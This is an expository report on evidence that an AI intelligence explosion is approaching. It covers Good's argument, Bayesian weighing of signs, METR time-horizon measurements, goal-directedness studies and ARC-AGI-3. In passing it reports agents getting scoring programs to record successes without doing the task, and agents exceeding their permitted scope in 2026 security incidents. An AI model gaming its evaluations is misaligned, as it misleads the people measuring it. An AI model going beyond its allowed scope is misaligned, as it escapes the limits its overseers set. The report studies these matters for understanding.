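# Evidence that an intelligence explosion is approaching: goal seeking, learning and self-improvement in software

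## What an intelligence explosion is and what counts as evidence of one

An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which each generation of systems builds the next one faster. Many writers expect it to cause the technological Singularity, a break in human affairs after which minds greater than human drive technological change that is too fast or too strange for people to foresee. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the standard argument for an explosion in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term "Singularity" its present meaning in 1993.

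For decades people could do little with these ideas except argue about them. AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so there is something to measure. But it is hard to tell which measurements would differ between a world where an explosion is approaching and one where AI simply keeps improving.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion by its outcome, as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by its rate, as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. (AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI systems.) If AI advanced at ten times its usual pace for a year and then stalled below human level, only the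 second definition would count that as an explosion. Rates are easier to measure, so most of the current evidence concerns them.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument. Laid out step by step, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
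2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same again. Good left this step implicit; Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells it out as a first AI creating a second, which creates a third, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

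Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this condition.

The first two steps are hard to fault, since one is a definition and the other is nearly a truism, but they don't establish that anyone will build such a machine. Good made that forecast separately, and was wrong to think it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

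The argument is weakest between the fourth step and the fifth. "Better" leaves open how much better, and how long the redesign takes. If each generation added half as much ability as the one before, the redesigning could go on forever and the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain. Whether gains shrink like this or grow depends on how research effort turns into progress, which no definition of ultraintelligence determines.

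In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed at the costs of building intelligent machines. He thought the main problem was building one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going on from there to a baby Newton would take only "a further small percentage increase in cost". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "explosive" progress in science, meaning far faster than ever before. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain with too many neurons becomes impossible to organise, but he thought this unlikely. His guess for the date of the explosion was 1978.

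The 1965 version requires a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, whereas the 1962 version requires one that is about as clever as a very clever person and knows how it was built. An intelligence explosion seems to require less than either, because a system that was better than people at designing AI could start one even if it was hopeless at law and poetry. This is why researchers such as Chan and colleagues have recently studied AI R&D rather than intelligence in general.

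### Minsky's conditions and Vinge's Singularity

Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints an argument by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, about what a program would need to improve itself. It would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. With a model of its own workings, it could then use its problem-solving power to improve itself. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine couldn't do this. He thought the programs of his day weren't quite smart enough, because they could only improve programs much simpler than themselves. But he wrote that once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

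This is more useful than Good's version for finding evidence, because it names abilities that a tester can look for one at a time. But it has the same gap, since a program could meet both conditions and still run out of improvements after finding a handful.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described the consequence of an intelligence explosion. He called the Singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and thought it would be caused by technology creating intelligence greater than human. Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking earlier of an approaching "essential singularity" in history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, however fast, while he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essential part. He listed four ways it could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their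 users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

An explosion of the kind Good described is one way the Singularity could come about, but it might also happen without leading to one. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI systems beyond human ability in every field may not speed up technology much, because running physical experiments and building supply chains takes time. Evidence that AI development is speeding up is therefore direct evidence about the explosion but only indirect evidence about the Singularity.

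### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that AI is "improving itself" may mean any of these:

- AI helps to improve AI.
- AI improves AI without people.
- Each improvement makes the next one come faster.

The usual label, recursive self-improvement, covers several different claims. Ord uses it very broadly, for research done almost entirely by people, research done entirely by AI, and everything in between, and he includes gains that soon taper off. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs its own successor with no human involved. For this report, the more useful sense is that AI improves AI in a way that makes the improved system better at making the next improvement.

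A report of 5 November 2026 shows why the distinction matters. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That supports the claim that AI helps. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training, which counts against the claim that people have dropped out of the process. These findings don't settle whether each improvement speeds the next, because a good new tool would double the rate of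 improvement and then leave it steady, whereas with compounding the improvements themselves would keep raising the rate.

None of the three claims implies the next. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, where better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips without causing an explosion. Full automation wouldn't guarantee acceleration either, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. AI R&D could also speed up substantially before AI has taken over all of it, a possibility that METR (2026) thought Anthropic's argument in its February risk report had overlooked.

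### The parts of the loop

Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism in two halves. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems. For the purpose of looking for signs it helps to cut the loop more finely:

1. Pursue a goal. The system takes an aim such as "make the next model cheaper to train", breaks it into steps and keeps at it until the work is done.
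2. Learn. It keeps what it found out, so that later work doesn't start from nothing.
3. Solve research problems. It finds a change that would make an AI system better, and can tell that the change is an improvement.
4. Change the system. It puts the change into the code, the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training).
5. Repeat with the changed system, which now does the next round of work.

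All of these have to happen, but not necessarily inside one program. A model whose weights stay frozen after release can still take part if its successor trains on what it discovered. Ord counts both a system that edits its own files and one that builds a new system. People can also supply some of the parts. If researchers choose every goal and check every result, the loop still runs, but no faster than they can choose and check.

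No single part of this process would produce an intelligence explosion on its own. An agent (a model that plans, acts through software tools, reads the results and continues) might work unaided for a month on a company's accounts without improving any AI. A system that learns well may learn nothing about AI research. A research result makes no difference to the next round until somebody builds it into a system, and a program that rewrites itself without testing the outcome is about as likely to get worse as better. Repeated rounds speed up research only if they improve the abilities used to do it, so making a model much better at drawing pictures would not make the next round faster.

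Critics now focus most on Minsky's requirement that a program recognise an improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is and discusses the idea that every self-improvement loop replaces human judgement with some automatic signal. Code and mathematics offer good signals, since a program can check whether an answer is right, and developers have trained models heavily on these tasks. He argues that it doesn't follow that the models are getting better at the rest of what self-improvement would need. Chan and colleagues emphasise instead that AI R&D happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, so agents can try a change, observe the result and keep what works. Both points seem right. A machine can measure whether a change made training cheaper, but it can't measure, at least not easily, whether a line of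 research deserves a year of effort. The dispute is over how much of the work is hard to measure in this way.

### What makes an observation evidence

Good was a Bayesian statistician, and Bayes' rule is the natural tool for weighing evidence of an intelligence explosion. One starts with a degree of belief and revises it as observations come in. Gizmodo reports that Good gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence could change a belief held at zero.

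Let $H$ stand for "an intelligence explosion is approaching" and $O$ for "progress is ordinary", meaning that AI goes on improving at something like its past rate. That rate is already high, so ordinary progress includes a good many impressive events. For an observation $E$ the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(O \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid O)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the observation is if an explosion is approaching than if progress is ordinary. If the ratio is 1, even a striking observation is no evidence either way.

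Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that an intelligence explosion is approaching. They might watch for a sign that ordinary progress would also often produce, or for one that it would seldom produce.

| Illustrative sign | Probability if an explosion is approaching | Probability if progress is ordinary | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the sign appears | Belief if it fails to appear |
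|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% | about 3% |
| Rare | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | about 53% | about 6% |

Seeing the common sign raises the estimated probability of an explosion only from 10% to 14%, even though the sign appears in nine out of ten cases where an explosion is coming. The rare sign appears in only half of those cases, but seeing it raises the probability to 53%. Not finding the common sign lowers the probability more than not finding the rare one.

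How much a sign should raise the belief depends mostly on the sign's probability under ordinary progress, which people tend to leave out. If the rare sign had a probability of 0.2 under ordinary progress instead of 0.05, seeing it would raise the belief to only about 22%. A lot of disagreement about particular signs is probably disagreement about this probability, which neither side has written down.

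Signs also overlap. Five independent common signs would raise the belief from 10% to about 46%. But if all five are benchmark scores that rose because developers adopted one new training method, they count as roughly one sign, and the belief should rise only to about 14%. Salvaggio attributes a number of recent gains in coding and mathematics to a single method, which rewards models for answers that a program can verify.

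Even without exact probabilities, one can ask whether an observation is more likely under one hypothesis than another. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that a survey of staff about their use of the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing and earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be. In Bayesian terms, staff might well have given similar answers whether the risk was high or low.

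The November finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up is stronger evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (processing power) did not explain it, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A result that surprises an informed forecaster is more likely to be informative. But outsiders can't check all of it, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said that it is hard to say by how much.

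### Early signs, late signs and false alarms

A leading indicator appears before the event it points to, and a lagging indicator appears only once the event is under way. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their list of what governments should ask companies to report. Reports on how much research is held back by shortages of compute or data, or by tasks that are hard to automate, would help governments judge how likely an explosion is. Reports on the share of research contributions that AI makes, and on the pace of progress, would help them detect that one has begun.

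Early signs tend to be ambiguous because many different futures could follow from them. Some that look like acceleration have more ordinary explanations. The length of task that AI models can complete, which METR measures by how long the task takes a skilled person, grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed the faster growth to developers' rising spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and predicted that growth would slow once that spending became a sizable fraction of the total. If that explanation is right, the faster growth is real but is only weak evidence of a feedback loop.

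Total revenue can grow at an accelerating rate even when each company's growth rate is constant, because the faster-growing companies make up a rising share of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows the combined revenue of leading AI companies growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold, at an annual rate, in early 2026. But throughout that period OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company has revenue of 9 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, though neither company's growth has sped up.

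Late signs are more convincing, but they take longer to detect. METR dated the change in Anthropic's rate of progress to October 2025 and published the finding thirteen months later. Some delay is unavoidable, because detecting a change in a trend requires data from before and after it. Secrecy adds to the delay. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed, but the unreleased models rule this out. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR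 estimated that the speed-up in October was about twofold, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, so the estimate does not settle whether the threshold had been reached by then.

A software-driven explosion would make such delays more harmful. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, while legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and they warn that it may be too late to act once the process begins. Vinge suspected that the triggering event would surprise even the researchers who caused it. That is a reason to pay attention to weak early signs, but someone who acts whenever the probability reaches 14% will be acting on a false alarm about six times in seven. That rate may be acceptable for a precaution that imposes little burden, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does,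 but it is much harder to justify for one that imposes a heavy burden.

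## Pursuing goals by deliberation: planning and finishing long tasks

The self-improvement loop needs a system that can pursue a goal for as long as the work takes. A single result in AI research may take a person days or weeks, so a system that loses track of its goal after ten minutes can contribute little, however good its individual answers are. Deliberation is a procedure for keeping to a goal. The system keeps a description of the goal and compares it with the current situation. It considers what different actions would lead to, takes one, and revises its plan if the result differs from what it expected.

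### From means-ends analysis to agents

Programs have worked this way since the 1950s. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built their General Problem Solver around means-ends analysis. The program finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't take the action yet, it sets a smaller goal of making the action possible.

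Suppose a robot has to fetch a box from the next room, and the door is shut. Its program looks for the difference between the current situation and the goal, which is that the box is in the wrong room. Carrying the box would remove that difference, but the robot has to be beside the box to carry it, so the program sets the subgoal of getting there. The robot could walk there if the door were open. It can open the door right away, so it does, then walks through, picks up the box and carries it back. The program found this sequence itself by working backwards from the goal.

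The method requires somebody to list every action with its conditions and effects, and the world must behave as listed. It also has to search through possible sequences of actions, and with ten possible actions at each step there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of twenty steps. Means-ends analysis skips most of them, but did so reliably only in small, tidy worlds.

A present-day agent runs a similar loop without the list. Say a researcher asks one to cut the memory that a training program uses by a fifth, without changing its results:

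1. The scaffold (the software around the model) puts the request into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes. It adds a description of the tools, such as commands for editing files and running programs.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, perhaps one that runs the program and records its memory use.
3. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the context, which now holds both the goal and the present state.
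4. The model compares the two and edits the program. Suppose memory use falls by a third but the results change. The next output shows this, and the model repairs the edit or tries another.
5. The loop goes on until the model declares the task finished or the run reaches its limit of time or text.

The model predicts what an action will do from what it learned in training, so its predictions cover far more situations than any list could, but they can be wrong. The goal exists mainly as text in the context, and an agent can drift from it after hours of further output. The scaffold also matters. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent improvement probably comes from harnesses, code interpreters and automatic checks rather than from larger models. This makes little difference to the self-improvement loop, since a better scaffold also helps an agent do more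 research.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. The hours an agent itself works would be a poor measure of its ability, because a slow agent would score well.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons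 of Frontier AI Models*.

METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the $t$ at which $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the log odds are 1.386, so the 80% horizon is shorter.

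An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Taking 16 hours at face value, the curve can be rebuilt from those two points:

- From 3.1 hours to 16 hours is 2.37 doublings, and the log odds fall by 1.386 over them. So $\beta$ is about 0.585 per doubling.
- From 16 hours to a 40-hour working week is another 1.32 doublings, which lowers the log odds to about −0.77.
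- Log odds of −0.77 are odds of about 0.46 to 1, or a 32% chance of success.

So a "16-hour" model should still complete about a third of week-long tasks, if the suite had enough of them and the curve held at that length, though both conditions are doubtful. If the true 50% horizon were 30 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the share would be 46%. A different curve would also change the estimate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord considers a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. With a half-life of 16 hours, the chance of completing a 40-hour task is only 18%. That curve would also put the 80% horizon at over five hours, well above METR's figure, but METR's figure itself comes from a logistic fit.

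A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that included GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, however many of them an agent solves.

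### The series and its doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The table adds Claude Opus 4.5 and the two later models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Released 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
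| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Added to chart May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimated June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |

Estimates of how fast this series is growing vary with the source and the start date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.3 a year. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (about 7 times a year) and 89 days for those released since 2024 (about 17 times a year). The commonly quoted doubling time of four months, which multiplies the horizon by 8 a year, lies between these two estimates.

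Most of the difference comes from the starting date. Growth sped up around 2024, so a fit that starts later gives a shorter doubling time, but it also uses fewer models, so a single unusual one affects it more. The data changed too. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new tasks, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' horizon estimates by up to 20%. The fits also leave out the newest results. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours, which the tasks can't measure properly, so its fit can't show whether growth sped up or slowed beyond that point.

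Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about ten months if it doubled every 89 days, but in about two years if it doubled every seven months.

The early 2026 results surprised at least one careful forecaster. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15. By March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts were much too conservative. This is evidence against the old seven-month trend, but not necessarily for a feedback loop, because heavier spending on reinforcement learning could also explain the faster growth.

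### Few long tasks, cheating and clean conditions

To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and long tasks are scarce. The January suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 of 170 in the earlier suite. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its estimate, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. Lee reports that David Rein, a researcher at METR, warned on Twitter that the estimate was very noisy. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all the tasks as lacking a valid human time, for which METR used an expert's guess instead, and Cotra says such guesses are more common among the long tasks.

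Cheating makes the estimates less certain. Agents sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended, and METR's reviewers have to decide how to count those runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate of the horizon was 11 hours when those runs counted as failures and over 270 hours when they counted as successes, and METR did not regard its figures for the model as robust. Because there are so few long tasks, reclassifying a handful of runs can shift the whole curve.

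METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But if METR's testers were stronger on the harder tasks, the slope could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

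Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute tasks and 30-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and o1 look less impressive and the progress since then more so. They also warn that difficulty may level off again among longer tasks, where nobody has measured it yet. If so, a modest gain in ability could suddenly lengthen a model's time horizon, which could be mistaken for a sign of an intelligence explosion.

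Another complaint is that a 50% success rate is too low a standard. Marcus points out that the graph doesn't address reliability, and that there is plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. The curve for Mythos Preview supports his point, since it crosses 95% at about half an hour and 99% at about four minutes. (The second number is only illustrative, because METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.) How much this matters depends on whether somebody can check the work easily. If they can, the agent can try again, but retries help less than they would if they were independent. Four independent tries at even odds would produce at least one success 94% of the time. With independent tries, Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% of the sets of repeated runs to be unanimous, but 83% were, so an agent that fails a task once will probably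 fail it again.

The biggest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. METR uses only tasks that a program can score, which excludes most work that calls for judgement. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, they seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and few of them penalise mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. It is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, because its tasks cover software and machine learning, which are a large part of AI R&D. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

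Company data give some idea of the size of the gap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Mythos Preview curve would predict about 80% and 70% for these task lengths. The shortfall is large, though the comparison is loose because the models differ and because someone who knows the code probably gets more done in three hours than one of METR's contractors, who is new to it.

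Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four figures puts the horizon at 50% success at under an hour in March and two to two and a half hours in October, though the fit is rough because there are only two points per date. These estimates imply a doubling every three and a half to five months, which is close to METR's trend but starts from a much lower level. So there is good evidence that agents can do less real work than the chart suggests, but mixed evidence that they are improving more slowly.

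METR has since tried to close the gap itself with a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

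### Whether finishing tasks shows goal-directedness

Finishing a long task does not prove that an agent is pursuing a goal, since a calculator finishes every sum it is given without pursuing anything. An agent that hits errors in a twelve-hour debugging job and recovers from them does look as if it is pursuing one. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons partly to a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and means-ends analysis was designed to choose new means to the same end. Failure is equally ambiguous, since *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

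Researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness separately. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, asked how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is maximising some objective. Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), instead asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They tested models on the separate skills that a larger task needs, worked out how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task, and compared this with how well it did. In simplified form:

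$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score from acting at random}}{\text{score its skills allow} - \text{score from acting at random}}$$

Suppose random action scores 10 on a task. A model that scores 50 when its skills would allow 90 has a goal-directedness of 0.5. A weaker model that scores 40, the most its skills allow, has a goal-directedness of 1, although it did worse on the task. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. The scores are out of date because the models are from early 2025 or before, but the method still applies. If a model leaves part of its ability unused, horizons could grow quickly, because training it to persist could lengthen the tasks it finishes without teaching it any new skill.

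The 2026 study varied the setting instead. Its agent coped when the researchers transformed the environment without making it harder, and when reaching the goal required intermediate goals, as one would expect of something that pursues an end by whatever means are available. But irrelevant features that resembled a goal also affected its behaviour. The researchers also trained probes (small programs meant to read information from a model's internal activity) to look for a representation of the goal, because one can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has a goal or just a habit that happens to produce the same result.

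Whether an agent "really" has goals probably matters little for the self-improvement loop, as long as the agent keeps working until the task is done. Who chooses the goal matters more. In all these tests a person chooses it, and an agent that pursues a given goal very persistently may still be bad at choosing one. In several security incidents in 2026, agents went beyond their permitted scope while doing work that people had set them. The Indian Express links incidents of this kind to current worries about autonomous agents.

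There is less evidence about how well models choose what to work on, and it is less favorable. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which requires deciding what is worth measuring. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such choices because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

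## Learning that lasts beyond training

People get better at choosing research directions partly by remembering how their earlier choices turned out. An AI system can do this only if what it learns on one project is still available on the next. Current systems learn in four ways, which differ mainly in what changes and how long the change lasts.

| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts |
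|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights, before release | As long as the model is in use, in every copy |
| Learning in context | Only the text that the model reads as it works | Until the conversation ends or the scaffold drops the text |
| Saved notes and skills | Files that the scaffold keeps and shows the model later | Until someone deletes them, but only for agents that read them |
| Updating a deployed model | The weights, after release | Until a later update overwrites the change |

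Suppose an agent discovers that a team's test script gives wrong results when two jobs run at once. If it learns only in context, it can work around the problem for the rest of the session, but an agent in a later session will have to discover the problem again. If it writes a note, later agents can read it, provided the scaffold finds the right note among thousands. If developers train the lesson into the weights, every copy of the model can use it without looking up a note.

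An intelligence explosion needs gains that last, because each round has to start from where the previous one stopped. If every project made an agent 5% better at the next one, it would be about 2.7 times as good after twenty projects, but if it started afresh each time, it would never get more than 5% ahead. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a model edited its own weights to do better at mathematics. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not add up. Gains also have to spread between agents, since a lesson that stays with one agent makes little difference to a company that runs thousands.

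### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of 135 small games, 110 of which it keeps private. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. It has to find out by acting, and the later levels of a game combine lessons from the earlier ones.

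The score compares the agent's actions with those of people. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the human baseline $h$ for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent that finishes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

and later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5. Suppose people need 10 actions on every level, and an agent takes 10 on the first level, 20 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so it gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15, or 15%, for the game.

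When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, though OpenAI has an interest in a low figure and the private games are harder. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without lowering its score.

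On the foundation's standard harness, the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports later scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt.

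The scoring formula accounts for some of the steepness of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. An agent that finished every level with four times as many actions as people would score about 6%, while one that needed only 26% more actions than people would score 63%. ARC Prize also found that results are close to all-or-nothing, because once a frontier model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A moderate gain in ability could therefore have produced a large part of the rise.

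Training aimed at this kind of puzzle may also account for some of the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined its rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

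Astra also scored much higher, 99.9%, on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The second harness keeps the reasoning and summarises the history when it grows too long. On this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result on the standard harness. OpenAI had seen the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. So a good part of what held the models back on the standard harness was the loss of their earlier reasoning.

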